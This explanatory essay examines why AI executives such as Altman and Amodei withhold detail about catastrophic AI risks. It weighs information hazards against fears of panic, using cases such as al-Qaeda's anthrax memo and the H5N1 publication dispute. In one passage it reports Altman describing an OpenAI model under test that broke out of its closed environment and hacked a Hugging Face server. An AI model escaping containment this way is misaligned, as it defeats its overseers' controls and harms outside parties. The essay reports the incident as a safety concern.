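# Why AI company leaders say they stay vague about AI dangers, and how to tell restraint from evasion

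## What do AI company leaders say they hold back, and why?

The heads of the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in 2015 that developing superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed it. *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, an April 2026 column in the newsletter Platformer, gives these examples and several more.

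Catastrophic risk, in this debate, means harm on the scale of mass death, or people permanently losing control over AI systems. The leaders who warn of it sometimes omit specifics. One may say that AI could help somebody make a biological weapon but decline to explain how. Another may say only that things could go terribly wrong. The usual explanations are that details of biological or cyber misuse could guide an attacker, and that blunt language could cause panic or persuade people that nothing can help.

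The two reasons justify leaving out quite different things, but they are easy to confuse because leaders present both as protecting the public from harm that speech might do. Leaders have stated the first reason much more clearly than the second.

### Two reasons and three kinds of content

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term covers several types of harm, but AI executives mean information that would help an attacker. A company that tests its own model may learn exactly where the model would be useful to someone building a weapon, and publishing those findings would save that person some of the work.

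The panic or fatalism reason is about how listeners might react. Disaster researchers use "panic" narrowly, for flight or other self-protection that ignores other people and makes matters worse. Being worried or furious with an AI company doesn't count. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome cannot be changed, which removes the reason to act. Panic leads people to do too much and fatalism leads them to do nothing, but either would give a speaker reason to choose milder words.

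A company's knowledge about a danger can be divided into three kinds. Method detail is information on how to carry out an attack. A test result is what an evaluation of a model found, such as a score or a success rate, without the attack method. A risk judgement is the speaker's conclusion about how likely and how bad the danger is, and what to do about it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of January 2026, Amodei refuses to give method detail about biological weapons, but he does share a test result and a risk judgement. He reports that measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The field calls this uplift, meaning the extra success a person has at a harmful task with an AI model, compared with other tools such as a search engine. He judges that there is a serious risk of a major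 attack, with casualties potentially in the millions.

The information-hazard reason mainly covers details of attack methods. Reading that a model may double an attacker's odds, or that Amodei is worried, doesn't teach anyone how to attack. Test results can carry some risk, because a detailed step-by-step breakdown can start to reveal the method, and someone malicious might use even a bare score to choose a model. But a company can usually avoid these problems by reporting results in less detail, and this risk never requires it to be vague about its own opinion.

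Fear of causing panic or fatalism is a reason to hold back the judgement that millions could die, more than the technical details. That judgement might alarm people, but hardly anyone would panic over a laboratory protocol they cannot follow. A speaker who took this reason seriously would soften the judgement first and probably drop the alarming numbers too, though voters and lawmakers need both. This reason also applies much more widely than the information-hazard reason. It would apply fully to loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against the people who are supposed to run it. The information-hazard reason barely applies there, because loss of control mostly involves no outside attacker whom a description could help.

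### 2023: a vague warning and a coarse one

Altman gave the best-known short version of the warning in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, in an interview with the investors' newsletter StrictlyVC. He said the bad case "is, like, lights out for all of us", and that he thought this was important to say. In the short term he worried more about accidental misuse. Jimenez complained in the PC Gamer article *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'* that Altman had talked about the future "in the vaguest way possible".

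The complaint is fair, though Altman stated his judgement of the risk very bluntly. He left out everything that would let a listener check it, such as what would go wrong and how likely that was. None of this describes a method an attacker could use, so worry about attackers cannot explain why he left it out. Fear of causing panic doesn't explain it either, since someone trying to keep people calm would not say "lights out for all of us". Altman gave no reason. His closest comment on how he talks was about the good outcome, which he called so good that "you sound like a really crazy person when you talk about it". He may simply have had no specifics to offer in early 2023.

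By contrast, in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Amodei sorted AI's risks into short, medium and long term (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He asked the senators to focus most on the medium-term risks, two to three years away, and among those on biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. "I will describe our findings at a very coarse level of detail here," he wrote, and he offered any senator a fuller private briefing.

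Amodei's account to the senators was coarse, but it had substance. He said that certain steps toward causing harm with biology require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that the models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued on the same trend, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers put safeguards in place. He added that the government officials who had heard the detailed version had all found it disquieting. He had given the senators a rough test result and a risk judgement with a timeframe, which is more than Altman had offered and much easier to hold someone to.

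The written testimony does not explain why the description had to be coarse, but Anthropic gave the reason in a blog post dated the day after the hearing. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described the company's red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It called the details of the findings "highly sensitive" but said the company believed it was important to share the takeaways. Anthropic itself therefore publicly drew the line between method detail and the rest.

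The post also disclosed part of the test result. Experts who probed the model for more than 150 hours found that it could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though not often in most areas. In others, it did so often. Anthropic thought the help it gave an attacker was probably small at that point and growing fairly fast. The company was briefing governments and other AI laboratories on the details. This was an early case of tiered disclosure, in which the amount of detail each audience gets depends on its need and trustworthiness.

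According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Amodei repeated the finding and the extrapolation in his opening statement without toning them down, and called the prospect "a grave threat to US national security". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already said that the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary", and that the three witnesses' written testimony reinforced those fears. He said he meant no disparagement. He thought the witnesses had given "objective fact-based views", and he wanted to get on with writing laws. One senator's reaction doesn't show how the public would react, but Blumenthal had just been told of a possible mass-casualty danger by people in a position to know, and his complaint was about the slowness of Congress.

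### 2025: a redacted report and a charge of sugar-coating

Anthropic tightened its models' safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and in May 2025 it published a redacted report on them, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*. A notice at the front explains that Anthropic kept some details for its internal version. Its examples are proprietary business information, material that threat actors could use, and early analysis that the company was still refining.

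Only the material about threat actors is an information hazard. Withholding proprietary information protects a business, and withholding preliminary analysis protects the company from publishing something that turns out to be wrong. Both can be good reasons. But Anthropic lists all three together in its notice and doesn't say how much of the missing material falls under each, so readers can't assume that every gap in a safety report is there to thwart terrorists.

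The same month, Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and he accused others of "sugar-coating" AI's effects. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, later cited the prediction as one source of the backlash against AI. Amodei was talking about employment, so people stretch his charge when they quote it as an accusation that his rivals hid the risk of extinction. Even so, the charge was about risk judgements rather than method detail, because he thought people who ought to know better were making the outlook sound milder than it was.

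Altman soon afterwards published "The Gentle Singularity", a post of nearly 2,000 words about an astonishing and mostly pleasant future. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* described it as a "strategically-timed counternarrative to mounting AI anxiety", aimed partly at Amodei's job warnings. That may be right, but it is the commentator's own reading, and he doesn't quote Altman saying he wrote cheerfully to calm people. If that was the plan, OpenAI did not stick to it for long. In November 2025 the company publicly warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could bring "potentially catastrophic" risks, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported.

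### Amodei's essay of January 2026

In one part of his essay, Amodei declines to say something, and in another he argues for how people should talk about AI danger in general. He gives different reasons for each.

Amodei declines to explain how anyone would build a biological weapon, "for reasons that should be obvious", which he does not spell out. He spends one sentence on this refusal, then discusses the danger "at a high level" for many paragraphs. He says AI models may be approaching, or may already have, the knowledge needed to make and release such weapons. He worries mainly that a model could patiently help someone over weeks or months, as a support technician helps a person who is bad with computers, and less about any fact it has stored. He says measurements in mid-2025 led Anthropic to release its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections. He thinks models without safeguards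 may soon be able to guide someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process.

He also gives the best objection he knows of, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise. Most people who want to kill at random are disturbed and impatient, so a project that takes months may not suit them. He gives this some weight and would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks it offers little protection over several years and millions of people. He explains all this without describing how to carry out an attack. Readers still get a test result, a fairly precise risk judgement and the main argument against it, and they lose almost nothing because of what he withholds.

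The essay returns to the point in footnote 27, attached to a passage supporting transparency laws for AI companies. Amodei writes that "obviously" no company should have to publish "technical details about the specific steps" toward a biological weapon that its safeguards block. He adds that the two American laws passed so far, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already allow for this. The exemption he wants is small, because a company could still publish how much its model helps a novice, how often its safeguards fail and how worried its staff are without describing those steps. The footnote covers only what a law may require a company to publish, and doesn't address whether a company may choose to leave out other things.

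Amodei calls the argument "obvious" in the text and "obviously" true in the note, but he never makes it. He hardly needs to for a weapons recipe. It would be a problem if someone used the same word to justify withholding a score or an opinion, and Amodei's own reasoning doesn't support doing so. In another footnote, he dismisses people who think they have broken Claude's safeguards because they got one specific piece of information out of it. The threat he cares about is long, interactive, step-by-step advice. If a single technical fact is much less dangerous than that, a published percentage is even less so.

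Anthropic releases each model with a system card, a document reporting the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Amodei writes that these cards "aim for completeness" and often run to hundreds of pages. He wants companies to share the problems they find so that others can watch for the same ones.

Amodei makes his argument about tone much earlier in the essay, where he tells readers to avoid "doomerism". By this he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He calls the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". This is the fatalism reason, that people who are sure they will lose stop doing what might have saved them. Amodei offers no evidence for it there, but psychologists have studied whether frightening messages have this effect.

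He writes more about politics. In 2023 and 2024, he says, some of the least sensible people became the leading voices in the AI risk debate, often through sensationalist social media accounts. Their language reminded listeners of religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without evidence to justify them. "It was clear even then that a backlash was inevitable," he writes. The subject became polarised and then gridlocked, and by 2025 and 2026 the promise of AI was driving many political decisions, even though real danger had come considerably closer.

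In the backlash Amodei describes, people stop believing the warning, whereas in a panic they believe it and behave badly because of it. He therefore proposes better evidence and a sober manner, and doesn't ask anyone to soften their judgement of the danger. He doesn't soften his own either, writing in the essay that humanity "needs to wake up" and that a competent official might describe the coming situation as the most serious threat to national security in a century. He also doesn't seem to fear that the public will panic. In a footnote, he writes that the public does seem very concerned about AI, that some of its worries are misplaced, and that its reaction gives him hope for a consensus on dealing with the risks.

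Amodei's position has two problems. First, "quasi-religious" and "sensationalistic" are vague words, and the head of an AI company decides which of his critics they fit. He denies that AI turning against people is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", and people with a considered argument against him on that point could find it dismissed as doomerism. Second, he thinks much stronger government action may become justified, but says it would take stronger evidence and "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules", which a vague warning cannot provide.

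Near the end, Amodei writes that the people who work most closely with AI must first "simply tell the truth" about where humanity stands. He says he has always tried to do this and is now doing so "more explicitly and with greater urgency". This implies that he was less explicit before, but he doesn't say why.

### Altman and OpenAI through 2026

Altman published a blog post in April 2026, hours after a man threw a petrol bomb at his house, and people have quoted it ever since as a plea for quieter talk about AI. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes him as writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that it was important to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" so that there would be fewer explosions, "figuratively and literally".

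Critics objected to the second line. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that Altman had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms and did so again in the post that called for calm. The column reasonably asked whether people should be expected to (non-violently) freak out at some point if AI might really be the greatest threat to humanity's existence. But Altman's stated reason for wanting calm was violence. He said explicitly that the public's fear was justified, and he did not say that people would panic or lose heart.

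It is unclear whose rhetoric Altman meant. According to The Decoder, he connected the attack with a critical profile of him, which he had initially called "incendiary", and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". This suggests he meant journalists who write about him at least as much as people who describe human extinction.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, came closer that week to asking people to soften their judgement of the risks. He told the San Francisco Standard, in remarks that Angelo reported, that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas has consequences. He described one camp that promises beachside homes for everybody and another of "doomers" with a dark view of humanity, and he said the industry needed to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families.

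The consequences Lehane has in mind again seem to be hostility and violence. He also complained that people kept predicting extreme things that "haven't come to fruition". That objection is about accuracy, and an honest speaker can make it without wanting to hide anything. The two objections call for different responses. If a prediction is wrong, the answer is to show where it is wrong. But if it is right and stating it has ugly consequences, Lehane would have to argue that people should say less than they believe, and he did not go that far.

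OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, was blunter in a staff memo that Platformer described the same month. She wrote that Anthropic's story is "built on fear, restriction" and the belief that a few elites should be in charge of AI, and told employees that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Dresser is a sales executive talking about a competitor, and she does not claim that fear harms the people who feel it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, responded that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic.

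Other people made the opposite complaint in April 2026. Fortune (2026) blamed the AI laboratories for years of talking too much about danger, with warnings about cyberattacks, bioweapons, mass unemployment and extinction, and remarked that fear is "pretty effective marketing". Within a few days, people had accused the industry both of spreading fear for profit and of wanting everyone to stay silent. The accusations can both be true of different people, or of the same person in different years. Neither fits a simple picture of executives who keep quiet to avoid scaring people.

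Altman returned to the theme on David Senra's podcast, in an interview that SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) dates to 23 August. He said people who build AI have "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining its benefits or how to mitigate its downsides, though they have spent years discussing extinction and lost jobs. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports that he named no company, but that many thought he was criticizing Anthropic. He also mocked the industry's manner with a parody that opened "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts".

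Altman wanted people to hear more about AI's benefits and about what could be done to reduce its harms. The second request would make warnings more specific, so he was not asking only for silence. In the same interview, he said he feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say.

By September he was stating that fear, and a worse one, plainly. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) summarises a post on X in which he wrote that AI progress "could go very badly" in two ways, both of which had to be avoided. In one, humans lose control of AI. In the other, one person, company or country uses it to gain enormous power, with results that "could be extremely dystopian".

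The next day, at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, Altman made headlines by saying, "I think the world is right to be afraid of this." Constantin (2026), in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, reports that he was referring to the fear that some AI companies could get too much power and push their worldview on people. He was not endorsing fear of extinction in that sentence, though he did name a "loss of control accident" as the other big challenge. He then described what he called the worst accident OpenAI had seen, in which an OpenAI model under test broke out of its closed environment and hacked into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This example was more specific than "lights out for all of us", and it concerned his own company.

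Altman has been just as open about the risks he would accept, so people who dislike his position at least know what it is. In October he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He would not trade those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI*, reported that he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control.

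Both chief executives published on 30 November 2026. Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to slow down, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Amodei also said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted Amodei's admission that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 he had earlier asked for.

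Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. This is a blunt judgement about risk from Altman, who had asked everyone in April to de-escalate.

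### Who actually appeals to panic?

Leaders at other companies have also spoken plainly. Hassabis signed the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, which makes a judgement about risk but includes no detail about methods. Angelo reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, predicted AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. That forecast is about work rather than catastrophe, but it doesn't suggest that he is anxious to avoid frightening people. Neither statement includes a reason for holding anything back.

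AI company leaders explicitly cite public panic less often than people commonly assume. In the statements quoted above, Altman, Amodei, Lehane and Dresser never say that they withheld something because the public would panic. Amodei makes a one-clause argument about fatalism and a longer one about political backlash. Altman and Lehane worry about violence and about a lopsided picture of the technology. These arguments are about how people in general, and mostly people other than the speaker, ought to talk. They do not explain any particular omission by the speaker. An executive may well have made the panic argument in private or on a podcast, but their best-known remarks do not rest on it.

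The word "panic" tends to come from people outside the AI companies. A headline writer at Riverfront Times, a small news site, used it for a story about Altman's April post, *Sam Altman Wants to ‘De-Escalate’ AI Panic*. The lines that reporters quoted from the post mention fear, anxiety and explosions, and Altman called the fear justified. Amodei, by contrast, gave his own reason for refusing to describe biological weapons, and Anthropic had been giving much the same reason since July 2023.

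## How can describing a danger help someone cause it?

Amodei's refusal to print a weapons recipe is easy to defend. A warning is a harder case because it may help the wrong person even though it contains no instructions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the debate most of its vocabulary for telling such cases apart in *Information Hazards* (2011). He sorted the harms that true information can do into more than thirty types, some as minor as spoiling the end of a film. He said he was not trying to settle how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. A speaker can therefore use his typology to identify possible risks, but not to decide whether a risk is big enough to justify silence.

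### Four types of hazard

Four of Bostrom's types matter most for statements about AI. A bakery that doesn't want a rival to copy its best-selling cake gives a harmless example of each.

A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In the bakery, the equivalent is the recipe card, with the quantities and the oven temperature.

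An idea hazard is a risk that comes from sharing a general idea, even without the details. A good pastry chef who hears that somebody has baked ice cream inside a meringue can probably work out how to do it, because knowing that it works helps. Bostrom makes the same point about the first nuclear bomb.

An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even something people already know. If a newspaper reports that customers are queuing round the block for one cake, a rival baker learns which recipe is worth copying, even if every recipe is in the public library.

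A template hazard comes from giving people a model to imitate. An apprentice who spends a month in a shop may learn its whole way of working without anyone explaining it.

A public statement about AI and weapons could help an attacker by supplying a missing step, pointing them to the most promising method, or giving them the idea in the first place.

How much harm revealing a step can do depends on which step it is. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many of the others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down, rather than a scientific result. Similarly, Amodei says openly that genomes are freely available, but he withholds the key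 steps and the know-how.

The risk also depends on who the attackers are. A few highly skilled attackers probably know the easily found facts already, so publishing those facts mostly helps everyone else. But Lewis and colleagues point out that if the worry is a large number of unskilled attackers, many of them might never find even an easy fact on their own. Amodei worries a great deal about unskilled attackers, so the fact that any expert could find a method is a poor excuse for publishing it.

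Attention hazards are more awkward, because a warning with no technical content, even just an opinion about risk, can create one. As Bostrom explains, someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless options for the best one. A warning narrows the search. The better defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

### The al-Qaeda memo

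The best-known evidence that this has happened comes from a computer that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the 2001 invasion. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, it held a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri, who had been reading a book about biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these very dangerous weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda started a small weapons programme the next month.

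Zawahiri didn't name the warning he had in mind. One candidate is a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people in the city. A photograph of him with the bag reportedly also turned up in Afghanistan. Cohen had judged the risk and illustrated it memorably, but he hadn't described a method for carrying out an attack.

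Lewis and colleagues accept that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's programme, but other evidence makes this less certain than Zawahiri's sentence suggests. George Tenet, the former CIA director, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Al-Qaeda had already included a committee for them when it formalised its organisation in the early 1990s, years before Cohen went on television. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a "longstanding ambition" and writes that the leaders saw these weapons as an obligation rather than an option.

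The two accounts fit together reasonably well. Al-Qaeda's leaders already wanted weapons of this general sort, and Western warnings seem to have steered them towards biology, which fits Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard. But the evidence is a single sentence from a man urging a colleague to start a project, and he may have overstated the enemy's fear to help his case.

The programme also failed. Al-Qaeda had the idea and the motive but lacked the skill. The work began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. Zawahiri had written that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach, but the microbiologist he found couldn't get what he needed and complained about money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory when the invasion began.

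That would have been a good argument in 1999 for letting officials give general warnings. It is weaker if an AI model can do part of the specialist's job, as Amodei fears. Lewis and colleagues note that information is especially hazardous when it substitutes for something an attacker lacks. An executive who says that AI models could help make a biological weapon is naming both a weapon and a possible source of help in making it.

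On the other hand, Amodei said so to the US Senate in 2023, and people have repeated it in public ever since. An attacker would learn very little from one more warning of the same kind. The attention argument also has limits. If unintended attention were enough to rule out a statement, it would have ruled out the Geneva protocol, in which Western powers publicly repudiated biological weapons between the world wars. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them.

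### Copying the last attacker

Amodei describes something close to a template hazard in footnote 24 of his essay. He writes that mass murderers choose their methods almost as "a grotesque sort of fad". Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and new ones often copied famous ones. In the 1990s and 2000s, mass shootings became more common and serial killing less so. He sees no technological change behind the shift and thinks the killers were simply copying each other. He cites no research for this, though the idea is plausible.

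If he is right, the main worry is publicity about attacks that have already happened. A company's published success rate doesn't give anyone a person to imitate, though a warning that dwelt on an imagined killer and his body count could come closer to doing so. Bostrom separately uses the term "evocation hazard" for vivid descriptions that stir up states of mind dry prose would not. Both risks are reasons to write warnings drily, but they are not much reason to leave out the probability.

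### What silence costs

Attackers are a small part of the audience for most information about a danger. Laboratories need it to develop treatments, lawmakers need it to write rules, and other researchers need it to check whether the danger is real.

A case from 2013 shows what can go wrong when the last group can't get it. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. Because no antidote existed, the journal agreed to their request to publish without the genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues explain that withholding the sequence severely restricted the number of groups that could work on an antidote. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original finding, including the claim about antitoxins. The danger was much smaller than it had looked, and the secrecy had made the mistake harder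 to discover.

Amodei himself repeats a finding that might help attackers as well as lawmakers. Some companies make genetic material to order, and US federal law doesn't require them to check whether an order contains a pathogen. A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 36 out of 38 such companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Lawmakers need to know about this gap to fix it, and Amodei uses the figure to argue for mandatory screening.

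Lewis and colleagues stress that much of the relevant biology is already public, and new results usually build on published ones. They judge a form of disclosure by how much advantage it gives defenders over plausible attackers, not by where it falls on a scale from openness to secrecy. The best form may well be something between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### A worked example with invented numbers

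The trade-off is easier to see with figures. Every number in this example is invented.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people, which means 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that a company knows a detail that neither attackers nor defenders know. Publishing it would raise the chance of an attack to 1.1%, but it would also help hospitals and vaccine makers prepare, which would cut the deaths from an attack by 5%, to 95,000. Expected deaths would rise to 1,045 a year, so the company should keep the detail to itself.

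Now suppose the detail is already in a public journal. Most of the attackers who could use it have found it, so the chance of an attack is 1.09% before the company says anything. A statement would draw some attention to the detail and raise the chance to 1.1%. Defenders have not acted on the paper because they didn't know which of thousands of papers to worry about, so the statement would bring the same 5% improvement as before. This time silence is worse, by the same 45 lives.

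| Invented case | Company's choice | Chance of attack per year | Deaths in an attack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail is secret | Stay silent | 1.00% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Detail is secret | Publish | 1.10% | 95,000 | 1,045 |
| Detail is already public | Stay silent | 1.09% | 100,000 | 1,090 |
| Detail is already public | Speak | 1.10% | 95,000 | 1,045 |

The company's statement can do more good than harm only if defenders still have something to learn. If they had already read the paper and acted on it, the statement wouldn't help them, and the extra attention would add about ten expected deaths a year.

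Let r be the proportion by which speaking raises the chance of an attack, and g the proportion by which it reduces the damage. Speaking is better whenever (1 + r) × (1 − g) is less than 1. In the secret case, r is 10% and g is 5%, which gives 1.045. In the public case, r is a little under 1%, which gives about 0.96. When r and g are small, speaking is better roughly whenever g is bigger than r.

The original chance of an attack and the number of deaths don't appear in the rule, because they multiply both sides equally. A leader who says that the danger is too terrible to discuss has therefore given no reason for silence. A larger catastrophe makes a wrong decision worse, whether that decision is to speak or to stay silent, but it doesn't change which decision is right.

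*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), which concerns the publication of AI research, names two of the factors that would determine these numbers in practice. The first is whether an adequate defence is possible. If it isn't, g is close to zero, so publishing a method brings almost no benefit. Software flaws are a more favourable case because the maker can often fix them. The second is whether somebody else would discover the same thing independently. If so, r is smaller.

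Nobody can measure r and g precisely, though trials of AI uplift in biology are meant to measure part of what drives r. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it. That seems right for a laboratory method, because an attacker could use it on the day it is published, while a vaccine takes much longer. They also say that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and a company's test results often do this.

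A company can also apply the rule separately to each part of what it knows. It can publish the parts with a high g and a low r, such as how worried lawmakers should be, and give the rest to people who build defences.

### When several people hold the same secret

People deciding whether to publish may reason that somebody else will do it anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is often true and why it is a problem.

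In one thought experiment, several people could each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone. Each honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains a random error. If publication is a bad idea, most of them will see that. But it takes only one person to publish, and that will be whoever overestimated the benefits the most.

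The effect is large even in small groups. If p is the chance that one person wrongly decides to publish, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's cases, the harm from publishing is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, which makes p about 16%. The chance that somebody publishes is then about half with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen, because the least cautious person in the group decides for everyone.

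Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could vote and accept the result, or defer to an institution that has authority over the question. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the safety concerns at a conference. People who can't talk to each other can each set a higher bar for publishing. In the paper's example, even two people should each demand a clearly positive estimate of the benefit, and four should each demand one nearly twice as high.

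The obvious objection is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, whose leak of the Pentagon Papers revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and admit that history does not clearly favour their principle. They answer that people may remember brave acts that succeeded better than those that failed, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes their admission about history central to its reply.

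The argument works well for a dangerous method that several companies with similar models may learn, and each of them should then hold back even if its own staff think publication would be harmless. But it works badly for a company's own test results and its leaders' opinions, because often nobody outside the company has them. If the company wrongly keeps quiet, nobody else can correct the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues describe the reverse of the curse, in which any member of a group can block a joint action and the most pessimistic member gets their way. A company that alone holds a test result can likewise block its publication on its own. The model also assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, which is a strong assumption about a business deciding whether to publish bad news about its own product.

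### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

The best-documented attempt to apply these ideas to a real publication concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but more than half of the 860 people with confirmed infections up to early 2018 had died, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Lewis and colleagues. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

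In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the experimental details. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board feared a bioterrorist attack. It also feared that publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely. Well-meaning researchers could therefore cause harm by copying dangerous work.

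The government meanwhile began working out how to give the missing details to people with "a legitimate need", according to a statement in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012). Critics doubted that anyone could draw up the right list of recipients. *Should the New Flu Stay Secret or Does Secrecy Kill* (Zimmer, 2011) includes the virologist Vincent Racaniello's argument that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments. Nobody would think to list them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said knowledge of the virus could be essential for developing treatments faster, as CIDRAP News reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper.

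The board met again in March 2012 and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The board had considered clarifications in the new manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information, according to a statement from the US National Institutes of Health, *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012). The government accepted the advice on 20 April, as Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*.

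The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers and new data, and a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's, so the reversal was not a clear victory for openness. Lewis and colleagues think the underlying arguments remain largely unresolved. They also warn that a public row over whether to release something draws attention to it and reveals to attackers which approaches experts think are especially dangerous. Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta before anyone in this dispute was discussing redaction.

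Even at its most cautious, the board asked the journals to cut only experimental details. It left them free to report that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, and it made its own worries public. The bird flu dispute is therefore a good precedent for an AI company to redact methods, but not to conceal its conclusions.

### Mirror life, 2024

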